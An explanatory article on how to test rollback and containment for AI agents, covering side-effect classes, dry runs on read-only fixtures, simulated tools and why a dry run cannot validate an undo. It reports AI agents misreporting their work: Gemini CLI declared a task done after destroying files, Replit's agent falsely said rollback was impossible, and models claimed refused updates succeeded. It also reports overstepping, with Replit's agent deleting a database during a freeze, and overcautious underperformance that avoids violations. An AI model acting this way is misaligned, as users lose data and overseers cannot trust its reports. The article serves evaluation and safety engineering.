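# Testing rollback for AI agents: dry runs on read-only fixtures and reversal of live side effects

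## Side effects, rollback and containment in AI agents

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model decides what to do next and other software does it. Agents answer customers, edit code, book travel and keep business records. Any change they make outside their own memory is a side effect. Some side effects, such as a wrong date in a calendar, are easy to correct, while others, such as a message sent to the wrong person, are harder.

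An agent's operators, the people or companies that run it, have two ways to limit the damage when it errs. Rollback is any attempt to return the affected systems to an acceptable earlier state, either by restoring a saved copy or by compensation, which means taking a new action that offsets the old one. Containment keeps the agent's effects inside a stated boundary, such as one customer's account or a spending limit, and stops further effects on demand. Operators want to know before release that both work, which is hard because most of what they need to test lies outside the agent, often in systems that belong to somebody else.

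### From a request to a result

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a description and the inputs it takes. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the process. A program sends the model the user's message and the list of tools. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its inputs. The program runs the operation, such as a database query or a file write, and adds the output to the conversation. The model then makes another call or finishes. Anthropic's servers run the operation for a few tools, such as web search. The model never runs anything itself or sees the code behind a developer's tool. It has only the tool's description and whatever its calls return.

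A model's choice passes through several steps before it affects, for example, a customer's bank balance. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from faults, distinguishes the request sent, the change committed and the result the task required. The request is the call as it leaves for the service. The change is what the service durably writes, such as a charge in a ledger or a row in a database. The result is the condition the user cared about, such as a correct balance. Each can happen without the next. A service may refuse a request, or it may commit a change that doesn't achieve the result because the request named the wrong account. The reply is also separate, since a service can commit the change and the confirmation can be lost on the way back (a lost acknowledgement).

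In *Remediation*, software engineer Jack Vanlightly (2025) describes a case in which a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move the files in a folder into a new sub-folder. The command to create the sub-folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. It then moved each file to a location that did not exist, which destroyed the files one after another. Afterward, it listed the original folder, found it empty and declared this stage of the work complete. A successful move would also have left the folder empty, so this check could not distinguish a successful move from the loss of the files.

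Controlled tests show milder versions of the same problem. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) gave 36 tasks to agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. An agent working directly from screenshots fully passed 18, and it often declared itself finished before a web page had saved its changes. Another agent, which wrote a plan first, passed 17 and sometimes altered neighbouring fields in a form when it revised the plan. Yang and colleagues' own system, which adds a separate verifier that checks fresh screenshots before accepting a task as done, passed 21 but took about twice as long as the screenshot agent. Three extra tasks out of 36 is too small a gain to support much of a conclusion. The failures are more informative than the score because they show that an agent's report that it has finished is weak evidence of the application's actual state.

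### The agent's state and the state of the world

Rewinding an agent is difficult partly because there are two things to rewind. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's situation into an epistemic state and a world state. The epistemic state is the agent's context (the text it is working from) plus the beliefs and information it has gathered. This is all data, so a program can always restore an earlier point by deleting what came later. The world state consists of the changes the agent has made elsewhere, which can be reversed only as far as the particular actions allow.

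Rolling back an agent's state without reversing its side effects can make matters worse. If an operator restores an agent to a point just before it made a payment, the payment stands but the agent has no record of it, so it may reasonably decide to pay again.

Rollback can be harder for agents that keep a memory from one task to the next. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey 435 works relevant to such systems and describe how a deleted record can survive in a summary or other derived copy. They also find that research concentrates more on how agents accumulate and retrieve stored information than on how they recover from bad information. The operator still holds every copy and can in principle find them all, but does not control a payment that has reached another bank.

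The agent is also a poor judge of what can be rolled back. In another incident that Vanlightly describes, Replit's coding agent deleted a user's production database during a freeze on changes, then told the user that a rollback was impossible. The user tried one anyway and recovered the data.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Recent work on agents mostly sorts actions into three classes, with small differences of wording. An action is reversible if some second action undoes it exactly. In the notation of Zhai and colleagues, an action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that

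exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id,

which says that carrying out *a* and then its inverse leaves the world as though neither had happened. Creating a file is an example, since one can delete it. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but some further action brings the world to an acceptable state: one can cancel a booked ticket and pay the fee. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists, or if the cost of one is prohibitive. Deleting the only copy of some data belongs here. (Actions that merely read need no undoing and fall outside the scheme.)

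The classes matter because they determine how far a mistake can be repaired. A reversible action can be undone by its inverse, usually with little effort. A compensable action always leaves some loss, and after an irreversible one there may be no way to meet the user's wishes in full. Zhai and colleagues argue that no improvement in the model changes this, which seems right, since a better planner can avoid a bad payment but cannot recall one. They also define a task's reversibility ratio, the share of its available tools that only read or are reversible, and use it to derive a minimum for the expected number of costly actions in a run. This step is less convincing because the ratio counts tools, whereas damage comes from calls. An agent with ten harmless tools and one for payments scores 0.91 even if every call it makes is a payment.

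Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because one can send a correction, and Yang and colleagues treat an erroneous notification the same way. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) instead classes the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message. Much of this disagreement is about what one is trying to undo. A correction repairs nearly everything that mattered if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but nothing if it contained somebody's medical history. For testing, the safer convention is the stricter one, which treats a sent email as a released effect, meaning a side effect that has reached a system or person the operator cannot restore, and a correction as a new message with effects of its own.

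Waghmare and Sufi use five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. "Hard to recover" covers cases where a human or an outside process must step in. For exact restoration, they require that a full record of the prior state exists, that the agent (or whoever it acts for) already has the power to write that state back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of past changes can meet the first requirement without meeting the others.

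Because of these conditions, an action's class depends on its circumstances and can't be determined from the tool's name alone. Waghmare and Sufi tested closing and reopening a browser tab that contained an unsaved draft. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and a draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

People disagree when they label tools in advance. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, and one of them then reviewed a sample with AI assistance. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were more severe. This comparison does not measure accuracy, because a single co-author approved suggestions, mostly in batches. But it does suggest that the labels depend heavily on what the person applying them assumes about who might be watching and who can carry out the repair.

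Existing tool labels are of limited help. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a standard for connecting models to tools, describes four hints that a tool's provider can attach: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside parties. None of the four covers whether an action can be undone. "Destructive" comes closest, but its opposite in the standard is "additive", and sending an email is additive even though it can't be undone. Under the standard, programs should also distrust all four hints unless they trust the provider, since a provider can mark a tool read-only even if it deletes files.

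### Where the problem comes from

Database engineers faced these problems long before language models existed. In the classic paper *The Transaction Concept*, Jim Gray (1981) describes a transaction as a group of actions that either all take effect or have no effect. The idea comes from contract law, where a deal binds every party or none.

To build this into a computer, Gray had to ask what happens to each action when a transaction stops halfway. "Unprotected" actions, such as writing to a temporary file, don't need to be undone. "Protected" actions, such as ordinary database updates, can and must be undone, so the system logs the old and new values of whatever it changes and works back through the log if the transaction fails. "Real" actions, such as operating a cash dispenser or an airplane's wings, cannot be undone. Gray credits the invention of logging to Theseus and Ariadne. Theseus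 unrolled a string as he entered the Labyrinth and followed it back out, which undid his entry but not his killing of the Minotaur.

Gray's rule is to defer real actions until the transaction commits, that is, until the whole group of actions becomes final. Before then, the system only records the planned actions. An agent that kept its emails as drafts until the end of a task would be following the same rule. This is closer to containment than to rollback, and it may be the best protection available for an action with no inverse.

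After a transaction commits, the only way to alter its effects is to run another transaction. For example, a firm that has underpaid someone pays the difference. Gray calls this a compensating transaction, and later writers extended the remedy, with some irony, to real actions. In *Jim Gray at IBM*, Lindsay (2008) suggests that to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies" could be the compensation for firing a missile.

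The example in Gray's paper that most resembles an AI agent's work is a human travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel for a customer, who then cancels. Each booking was a completed transaction with a separate company, so the travel agent cannot abort any of them and has to cancel them one by one. Gray proposes that every such step return the name and inputs of its own compensating transaction, which the system logs. If all else fails, the compensation can be a message asking a human for help. Outsiders can see the intermediate steps before the whole is settled, so the all-or-nothing property is lost.

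Rollback is harder when a transaction takes a long time. The transactions of Gray's day lasted a second or two, so a database could lock the records involved until they finished. An airline can't lock its seats for the weeks it takes to settle a holiday. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) gave the name "saga" to a long transaction written as a sequence of shorter ones, between which other users' transactions can run. The database system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions run to amend the steps that did.

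Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, point out that compensation need not produce the state that would have existed had the original transaction never run. Their example is a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. Whether to cancel the order and whether to keep the name depend on the shop's policy and can't be determined from a log. The paper also requires that a compensation, once begun, run to completion.

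That requirement is reasonable inside one database, which controls both the original change and its repair. But an agent's steps usually run through services with different owners, and any of those services may reject the compensating request. The model also chooses the steps as it goes, so someone must work out beforehand which compensation belongs to which tool.

### A 40-dollar refund

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle complaints. A customer writes in, and the agent refunds 40 dollars through a payment service, marks the order as refunded in the shop's own database, and emails the customer to confirm.

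The shop can reverse the database entry by writing the old status back, as long as it kept a record of that status and no outsider has acted on the new one.

The refund is compensable if the customer's card accepts a new charge for the 40 dollars. The shop cannot recall the transfer itself, and both Zhai and colleagues and Yang and colleagues list settled payments as irreversible.

The email becomes a released effect once it reaches the customer. It cannot be reversed, and a later apology does not change what the customer has read.

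Suppose the agent refunded the wrong order. In theory, the shop can remedy each step by restoring the order's old status, charging the customer again and sending an apology, but it has not yet tried any of these. Waghmare and Sufi warn that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. Which test could the shop run, before giving the agent real orders, to show that this mistake can be undone?

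## How a dry run against a read-only fixture works and what a pass shows

The shop's cheapest test is a dry run, in which the agent handles complaints as usual but its writes don't take effect. The agent runs against a fixture, which is a set of data and services that the tester prepares and holds fixed. A read-only fixture returns data when the agent reads, but rejects its writes or only records them. The shop can therefore give the agent hundreds of complaints without issuing any refunds, then check what it tried to do. This tests the agent's choices, which are where many bad refunds begin, but not the shop's ability to undo what the agent does.

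### Building the fixture

The tester first freezes a copy of whatever the agent will read, which for the shop means its orders, customers, messages and refund policy. The data has to stay frozen because the tester works out the right answers in advance. If order 7713 is the faulty one, it must still be faulty in the last run.

Some testers invent the data. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) generate a fictional company with deterministic code, so the same settings always produce the same customers and support tickets. Simulators of ten business products, including Salesforce and Slack, then serve those records to the agent. Code also computes each correct answer from the same records, so nobody has to write an answer key by hand.

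Other fixtures use recordings of real data. *AgentCheck* (2026) stores the real replies of an agent's tools during one clean run, then replays them with only one changed, so a developer can see how the agent handles an error message, for example. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar replay for comparing models, which gives a new model the tool outputs that an older model received in a real investigation. Recordings are realistic but brittle, because they have no output to return if the new model makes a tool call that the old one never made.

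A tester can also leave some reads live. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) report in *Screen Before You Serve* that the bank Nubank did this when it tested its customer-service agents. Tools that only read, such as a search of the bank's help articles, could stay connected to the real service, while tools that hold or change customer data returned synthetic replies. The live reads are accurate, but their results can change between runs, so the fixture is only partly fixed.

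The agent then gets read access through the same tools, with the same descriptions, as in real use. Every tool call passes through an interceptor, a program between the agent and the services. The interceptor lets reads through and stops writes, so it needs a way to tell them apart.

The interceptor that Sadon and colleagues built lets through calls to tools declared read-only. For ordinary web requests, it lets through the GET and HEAD methods, which only fetch data, and a few searches that use POST. One tool accepts a complete command for Amazon's cloud, and there the interceptor lets through operations whose names begin with a word such as "describe", "list" or "get". It treats any call it does not recognise as a read as a write, which is the right default.

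The first of these rules is the weakest. Sadon and colleagues can rely on a tool's own declaration because their tools call only simulators. A team that tests against real services can't rely on that declaration, because the provider's label may be wrong. Credentials without write permission are a sensible second barrier.

### Recording, replying and comparing

For each write, the interceptor records the target system, the operation and the full arguments. Without the arguments, a reviewer couldn't tell a 40-dollar refund from a 4,000-dollar one, since both are calls to the same tool. Sadon and colleagues grade a blocked call as if it had succeeded. For example, if an agent puts a confidential score in a reply to a customer, the run counts as a disclosure even though the customer never sees the reply.

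The agent still needs a response to its call, so the tester has to choose one. In most of their tasks, Sadon and colleagues use an error to tell the agent that the environment is read-only and nothing changed. In a few, they return what the real product would return after a successful change.

Both choices distort the test. A refusal reveals to the agent that something is unusual, and it cuts the task short. An agent whose refund fails should not go on to tell the customer that the money is on its way, so the tester never gets to see that email. (Refusals do provide a good test of honesty. In one task, the models told a clinic that a patient's record had the new allergy information in 10 of 57 runs, although the interceptor had refused the update.)

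A made-up success message lets the task continue but leaves the data unchanged. If the agent issues a refund, receives a success message and then looks up the order, the order will still show no refund. The agent may reasonably try again, and the tester will then record a double refund that the fixture caused. To prevent this, a program has to track the changes reported to the agent as successful. Much of the extra machinery in more elaborate dry runs does this.

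Once the run ends, the tester compares the recorded writes with what was permissible and with what the task called for. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, give a formal version of the permissions check. They define an "operational envelope" that includes a set of permitted actions Π, a set of subject areas Σ, safety conditions Φ and regulatory rules Γ. A run with states *s*ᵢ and actions *a*ᵢ complies if, at every step *i*,

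*a*ᵢ ∈ Π, domain(*s*ᵢ) ⊆ Σ, every φ in Φ holds in *s*ᵢ, and every γ in Γ holds for (*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ).

Their example is an agent that looks for money laundering. It may flag a suspicious transaction and file a report, but it may not approve a loan and must never reveal the report to the person it concerns. The run fails if the agent takes even one forbidden step.

Permissions are not enough, though. Suppose the customer complains about order 7713 and the agent misreads the number as 7731:

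| Recorded write | Arguments | Permitted? | Expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | order 7731, 40 dollars | Yes | No, wrong order |
| Status change | order 7731, "refunded" | Yes | No, wrong order |
| Email | the customer who complained, "we have refunded you" | Yes | Only if the refund is right |

The agent stays within its permissions but still pays the wrong person. The tester catches this in the dry run because they wrote down the expected order number beforehand.

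The tester must also check for missing writes, since an agent can avoid every forbidden action by doing very little. Amazon's Nova Pro had one of the four lowest violation rates among the 19 models that Sadon and colleagues tested, at 23%, but it completed only 30 of its 122 answered runs correctly. In another 64, it broke no rule but didn't do the job. To expose this, the benchmark includes "safe twins", tasks that resemble the risky ones but where the requested action is proper, so refusing counts as a failure.

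The recorded writes are better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's own account. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models unethical workplace requests, such as filtering job applicants by sex. In 16,822 cases, the model made a tool call that could change something and had at least one non-trivial argument. In 8.57% of these cases, the model refused or objected in its text while making a harmful call, so a tester who read only the text could have marked those runs as safe.

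Even a call's arguments need interpretation. A call to filter applicants with an empty list of criteria passes all three mechanical stages, though it may do nothing. Bonás and colleagues therefore use a language model to judge the harm and replay the stored calls against a simulated organisation to see what changes.

### Who works out the effect of a write

A recorded write is only a request, so the tester often also wants a prediction of its effect, such as which records it would alter or how many customers it would reach. Dry runs differ considerably in which program makes that prediction, and the prediction's accuracy is limited by the information that program has.

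The simplest place to put a dry run is in the agent's own code. The developer adds a flag that makes each tool describe its action instead of performing it. *Dry-Run*, a programming tutorial, has a language model guess the effects of a proposed command and rate how irreversible it is from 1 to 5. A hard-coded rule blocks anything rated 4 or higher, and a second model call reviews the rest. In the tutorial's demonstration, the model rated emailing 50 customers at 1 and adding a line to a personal notes file at 2, although the line is easy to delete and sent emails can't be recalled. It also rated a marketing email to 50,000 subscribers at only 2. The reviewer rejected both email commands, but it rejected the harmless note too. The model rated deleting old accounts from a user table at 5 and estimated that this would affect about 1,000 rows, although the program had never looked at the table.

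That is one small demonstration with one model, but the weakness is general, because code inside the agent can inspect what it's about to send but has very little information about what the receiving system will do with it.

Software that would carry out the change usually has better information. Terraform sets up servers and networks from a written description of what should exist. According to HashiCorp's documentation page *terraform plan command*, the command reads the current state of the real infrastructure, compares it with the description and lists the changes needed to make them match, without making any of them. A HashiCorp tutorial explains that an operator can save the plan to a file and apply it later, and that Terraform then performs only the changes in the file. HashiCorp warns that if somebody alters the infrastructure after a preview, the final effect may differ from it,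 and advises checking the final plan again before applying it.

In Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, the server that receives a request computes the preview. According to the official documentation, when a request carries the setting dryRun=All, the server checks that the sender has permission, fills in missing fields, merges the change with the existing record, validates the result and runs any additional checks that the operator has installed. It stops just before storage and returns the record that it would have saved. If one of the installed checks would cause a side effect, the server rejects the request. The server uses the check's own configuration to determine this, so here too the guarantee depends on somebody having labelled the software correctly.

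According to its documentation, Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real write, so an agent that can preview a deletion can also delete. Kubernetes also carries out a request for real if it includes dryRun without a value, a mistake that an agent composing its own requests could easily make. It would be safer for the interceptor to add the setting to every write than to rely on the model to include it.

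The preview also covers only what happens on the server. Some generated values, such as identifiers and network addresses, will probably differ in the real run. According to the documentation for Knative, which runs on top of Kubernetes, a server-side dry run starts no programs and contacts no external systems. The server can therefore accept a configuration that would fail as soon as it ran.

Nobody can recall a blockchain transaction after broadcast, so the preview is the last chance to catch a mistake. In *ChainClaw*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) built an agent for these transactions. The part that chooses an action has no access to the signing keys, and every state-changing action must first go through a simulation. A guard then applies fixed rules and has a language model reassess the remaining risk, and the user sees the expected result and cost before signing. This dry run screens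 one transaction just before it happens, whereas the shop wants evidence about an agent it hasn't yet released.

A more thorough approach is to let the agent write to a copy that the tester later discards. *ClawsBench* (2026) provides imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other office services, each with its own small database. The tester saves a snapshot before each task, lets the agent change the data and compares the final state with the expected one. Unlike with a read-only fixture, later reads reflect earlier writes, so a refund would still appear when the agent looks it up.

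The copy still has to behave like the original. To check this, *ClawsBench* compares the copy's replies with ones captured from real accounts, including the changes a request should cause. Building such a copy takes a lot of work. The simulator of Amazon's cloud that Sadon and colleagues use answers only 868 of the 2,403 operations Amazon publishes for the services it covers.

### Tools simulated by a language model

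Building copies of tools by hand is laborious, so some developers have a language model imitate the tools instead. An early example is ToolEmu (2023), in which one model imitated the tools and another judged whether the agent's actions were risky. Newer systems do more to keep the replies consistent. SynthTools (2025), for example, checks the arguments of a call and then generates a reply from stored information about the task, so a simulated airline can run out of seats.

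*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more complete designs. When an agent makes a tool call, Gecko first uses fixed rules to check that the tool exists, that the required arguments are present, and that each has the right type. A helper model then checks for subtler errors, such as a company's name where the tool expects its stock symbol. If the call passes, another model request generates a reply in the real tool's format.

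Gecko keeps a written summary of the simulated world, which a model updates after each call. If the summary has three apples in a shopping cart and the agent removes one, the new summary has two. Later replies are based on this summary, so the agent finds two apples when it checks. At the end, a judge model compares the summary with a checklist it wrote from the user's request. If the attempt falls short, the agent tries again from the original snapshot, using the judge's comments. When an attempt succeeds, Gecko gives the plan to a final agent, which does the task with real tools.

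Zhang and colleagues instruct that final agent to verify the plan's simulated values through its own tool calls, because Gecko's reply generator may have invented them. If the agent asks during the rehearsal for a record that the summary does not contain, the generator is instructed to invent a plausible one rather than report that it found nothing. It must also let a request to create, change or delete something succeed unless this would contradict an earlier reply. These rules keep a rehearsal going, but the flight in a successful plan may not exist, and the booking system may refuse a change that the simulator accepted.

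The Gecko experiments suggest how much invented data reduces the benefit of a rehearsal. On τ²-bench, a set of airline and retail customer-service tasks, GPT-5-mini succeeded 65.3% of the time without Gecko, 67.4% when Gecko simulated every tool during the rehearsal, and 71.8% when the rehearsal used real tools for reading and simulated only the writes. About two thirds of the gain depended on real reads. This is a good reason to use Nubank's arrangement, at least where real reads are safe and use few resources.

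The model-based checks are also imperfect. The argument check caught every violation of the fixed rules but only 63% to 71% of the subtler errors, depending on the helper model. The judge recognised 87.5% of failed attempts and accepted the rest. The checks are still useful for improving an agent's plans, but Zhang and colleagues say Gecko is not a high-fidelity replacement for real tools. A tester deciding on a release would want people or fixed code to check the results.

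### What a pass supports

A pass in a well-built dry run supports a fairly specific statement: on these inputs, this version of the agent chose permitted actions with acceptable arguments, and the interceptor caught the writes that passed through it. (A write that reached a service by some other path would not appear in the record at all.)

A dry run lets a tester find wrong orders, wrong amounts, wrong recipients and forgotten steps before any customer is affected. Nubank's simulations also exposed failed tool calls and a model server that lacked the component for reading tool calls. Any of these faults would have done more damage if discovered in live use.

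How far the statement extends to future complaints is partly a matter of statistics. Suppose the shop puts *n* complaints to the agent and finds no failure. Let *p* be the agent's true failure rate on complaints of this sort. If the runs are independent, the probability that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

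Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%. An agent that really failed on 1% of complaints would get through 300 of them without a failure only about one time in twenty. (This is different from a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1%, which would also depend on what the shop had reason to believe before the test.)

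If the shop handles 2,000 complaints a month, a bound of 1% still allows for 20 wrong refunds a month. The shop would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one in 10,000. A single failure among the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

Repeated runs of the same task are weaker evidence than the same number of runs on different tasks. In tests by Sadon and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 18 runs on refunds and order support. If those runs were independent, the upper bound on the violation rate would be about 15%. But they covered only six tasks, each run three times, and a model that handles a task well once will often do so again. If the three repeats always came out alike, there would be only six independent results, and the bound would be 39%. The right bound is probably between the two. The shop would therefore get much better evidence from 300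 different complaints than from 30 complaints run ten times each.

Trying many versions also weakens the bound, and simulation makes it easy to try many. Alcobaça and colleagues screened 29 configurations of one agent in over 16,000 simulated conversations before choosing one for a live trial. If the shop runs 20 versions 300 times each, and every version has a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 63%. The shop should test the winner again on fresh complaints, and start a new count after any later change to the model or its instructions.

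### Inputs and failures outside the test

The calculation assumes that future complaints resemble the tested ones. GPT-6 Astra had no violations on refunds but had 12 in 36 runs on tasks that involved confidential fields and misleading documents. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent at a Vietnamese bank that handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a rule for converting names dropped the accents. A test with unaccented names could have been repeated any number of times without revealing this error.

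Simulated customers are a particular worry. In Nubank's comparison of four released versions of an agent, the median simulated customer wrote 111 words per conversation, against 19 for real customers. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions. Its failure scores correlated with the real ones at 0.74, but four versions are too few to give that number much weight. A simpler simulator ranked the version that was best in real use as the worst. For the version with the most failures, the better simulator gave a failure score of 0.556, compared with 0.437 in real use. Simulated conversations can therefore help the shop choose between versions, but it shouldn't expect the same failure rate with real customers.

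The bound also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the checks catch only a fraction *s* of failures, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *sp*)ⁿ and the bound becomes roughly 3/(*sn*). With checks that catch 70% of failures, 300 clean runs give a bound of 1.4% instead of 1%. For a failure that can't show up on the fixture, *s* is zero, and no number of runs gives a bound. The 300 runs are evidence about refunds to the wrong order, because those appear in the recorded arguments. They can't show whether a card would reject the charge meant to reverse such a refund, because no money moves in a dry run.

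## Why a dry run does not test rollback

Suppose the shop extends its dry run to cover the undo. The agent issues a refund on the read-only fixture, which leaves the data unchanged. The tester then runs the undo program and compares the data with a copy from before the refund. The two match, so the test passes, but it would also pass if the undo program were empty.

### The argument in symbols

Let *s* be the state of the systems outside the agent, such as the shop's orders and its customers' balances. A write *w* turns *s* into a new state *w*(*s*), and a rollback *u* is right if

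*u*(*w*(*s*)) ≈ *s*,

where ≈ means that two states match in every respect that matters. (Somebody has to decide which respects those are. A log entry that records both the refund and its reversal is a difference, but usually a welcome one.)

On a read-only fixture, the interceptor stops the write, so the state after it is still *s*. The undo is also a write, so the interceptor stops that too. The tester therefore ends up checking that

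*s* ≈ *s*,

which is true whatever *u* is. A correct undo passes, and so does one that would empty the customer's account. Since a pass is certain whether or not the rollback works, it gives the shop no reason to become more confident in its rollback.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as an operation on the agent's current state, an earlier checkpoint and a list *C* of the side effects committed between the two. Rollback restores the checkpoint and runs a compensating action for each item in *C*. A dry run commits no side effects, so *C* is empty and no compensating action runs.

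The agent misread order 7713 as 7731 and refunded the wrong customer. If the shop's undo program gets the order number from the complaint about order 7713 instead of from the refund record, it will charge 40 dollars to a customer who never received a refund.

| Stage | Customer of order 7731 | Customer of order 7713 |
|---|---|---|
| Live, before the refund | 0 | 0 |
| Live, after the refund | +40 | 0 |
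| Live, after the undo | +40 | −40 |
| Dry run, at every stage | 0 | 0 |

In live use, the first customer keeps money that the shop didn't owe, and the second, who had complained about a faulty order, loses another 40 dollars. The dry run shows no change for either customer. The shop's total is back to zero, so even in live use, checking the day's takings would not reveal the fault.

Comparing the requests recorded in a dry run with the expected ones would reveal a wrong order number. But an undo often needs an identifier that the service creates when it carries out the write, such as a refund's reference number. In a dry run the service never creates one, so the undo has to use a made-up number.

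The test gets worse if it blocks the refund but lets the undo make changes. It then checks whether the undo leaves the starting state approximately unchanged, *u*(*s*) ≈ *s*. A correct undo fails this test because it charges a customer 40 dollars for a refund that never happened, and an undo that does nothing passes.

A dry run can test the rollback of the agent's own memory, because the agent actually writes to it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to review the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. External effects have also received the least research. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, only 27 offer any rollback mechanism, and fewer still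 reverse a committed external effect.

### Effects that a write sets off

A live write often causes changes that the agent didn't ask for. Databases run triggers, business software runs workflows, and other programs read the new value and act on it. An undo that perfectly reverses the agent's own write may leave all of these other changes in place.

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment built on ServiceNow, a product that companies use to manage equipment, staff requests and faults. The environment has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which the agent can't see. One workflow lowers a user's security clearance by one level if the user has more than three pieces of equipment. Another then takes away any equipment that the lower clearance doesn't cover. An agent that assigns somebody a fourth laptop receives only a message that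 the assignment succeeded. If it later takes the laptop back, neither workflow restores the clearance or returns the other equipment.

One example log lists 88 hidden changes, in four tables, after a single update. Four leading models of late 2025 completed between 2% and 8% of 50 tasks without breaking a stated constraint when they saw only the tools' replies, and between 14% and 30% when they also saw a log of the database changes. Newer models would probably make better use of the log, but no model can read a change that its tools don't report.

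In the shop, marking an order as refunded might return the item to stock, deduct loyalty points and tell the warehouse to expect a parcel. None of this happens on a read-only fixture, so the tester doesn't find out what the undo has to cover. The undo can also run too late. If an accounts program copies the day's refunds at midnight and the undo runs at 1 a.m., the accounts will still include the refund after the shop's database has been corrected.

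### Replies that change the next step

An agent chooses each step partly based on the last reply it received, so an inaccurate reply in a dry run can lead it to take actions it wouldn't take in live use. The tester may then check the undo for the wrong action.

*MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often simulated tools behave like real ones. It took 25 successful and 25 failed calls to Lark, a workplace messaging and calendar service, and repeated them on each simulator from the same starting state. A simulator based only on Lark's documentation agreed with the real service about success or failure in 58% of cases, where random guessing would give about 50%. It rejected 13 of the 25 calls that Lark had accepted and accepted 8 of the 25 that Lark had rejected.

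A second simulator, based on recordings of live calls, agreed in 94% of cases. With only 50 calls, the 95% interval is about 84% to 98%. Even if the true rate is 94%, a ten-call task would finish without a disagreement only about 54% of the time, assuming independent errors. The recordings came from real calls through dedicated test accounts, so the better simulator's accuracy depends on live testing.

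The details of a reply can matter as much as whether the call succeeded. *ClawsBench* lists 11 recurring types of error that its developers found and fixed when they compared their imitation office services with real accounts. In the most frequent type, the imitation returned a complete record after a change, while the real service returned only a few fields. An undo program that saved its backup from that reply would work on the imitation but have too little to restore from in live use. Another type is more directly relevant to rollback, because a write to the imitation had the wrong consequences.

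Small differences between a test copy and the live system can survive even when the system is simple. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. One set of solutions scored a perfect 100 on a local copy of the games but 94.42 on the official server. The local copy had accepted two clicks outside the grid that the server rejected.

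Fixtures also tend to be unusually reliable. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) added common network and website failures to three existing sets of web tasks, and the agents' success rates fell significantly.

### Changes between check and commit

Unlike fixture data, live data can change after an agent checks a record but before its write commits. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which one tool call reads some state and a later call assumes that state has not changed.

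Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents that operate web browsers, and all ten acted on pages that had changed since they looked. In one test, a ticket cost 500 dollars when the agent checked the price and 700 when it clicked to buy, although its instructions set a limit of 600. Planning an action took around ten seconds, during which the page could change. Checking the page again just before acting cut the gap between looking and acting to about 0.13 seconds and prevented every failure in the tests. Some gap remained because browsers have no way to check a page and click on it in a single step.

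How much this helps depends on how often the data changes. Suppose each order changes at random about once an hour while a complaint is open. With 2,000 refunds a month, about 5.6 orders a month would change during a ten-second gap. With a gap of 0.13 seconds, one order would change about every 14 months.

But changes don't always arrive at random, and a busy system can concentrate them in the gap between the check and the write. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) forced changes into that gap during 16 kinds of operation on a PostgreSQL database, such as deleting a file or granting somebody access. With or without a separate check before the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe. Five of the experiment's eleven conditions, also 45.5%, involved a harmful change, so the separate check seems to have stopped none of the unsafe writes.

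The alternative is to make the condition part of the write, as in "delete this file only if nobody is using it". The database then checks the condition at the moment it makes the change. Zheng and colleagues recorded no unsafe writes in 3,520 trials with this method, but it didn't stop any of the five additional hazards that their conditions didn't cover.

Other people's changes also affect what counts as a correct rollback. Suppose the customer updates the delivery address after the agent's mistaken refund but before the undo, and call this change *v*. The shop now wants *v*(*s*), the original order with the new address. An undo that restores a saved copy of the whole order produces *s* instead and deletes the customer's change. A tester would never see this fault on the fixture because nobody else writes to it.

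### Wider permissions

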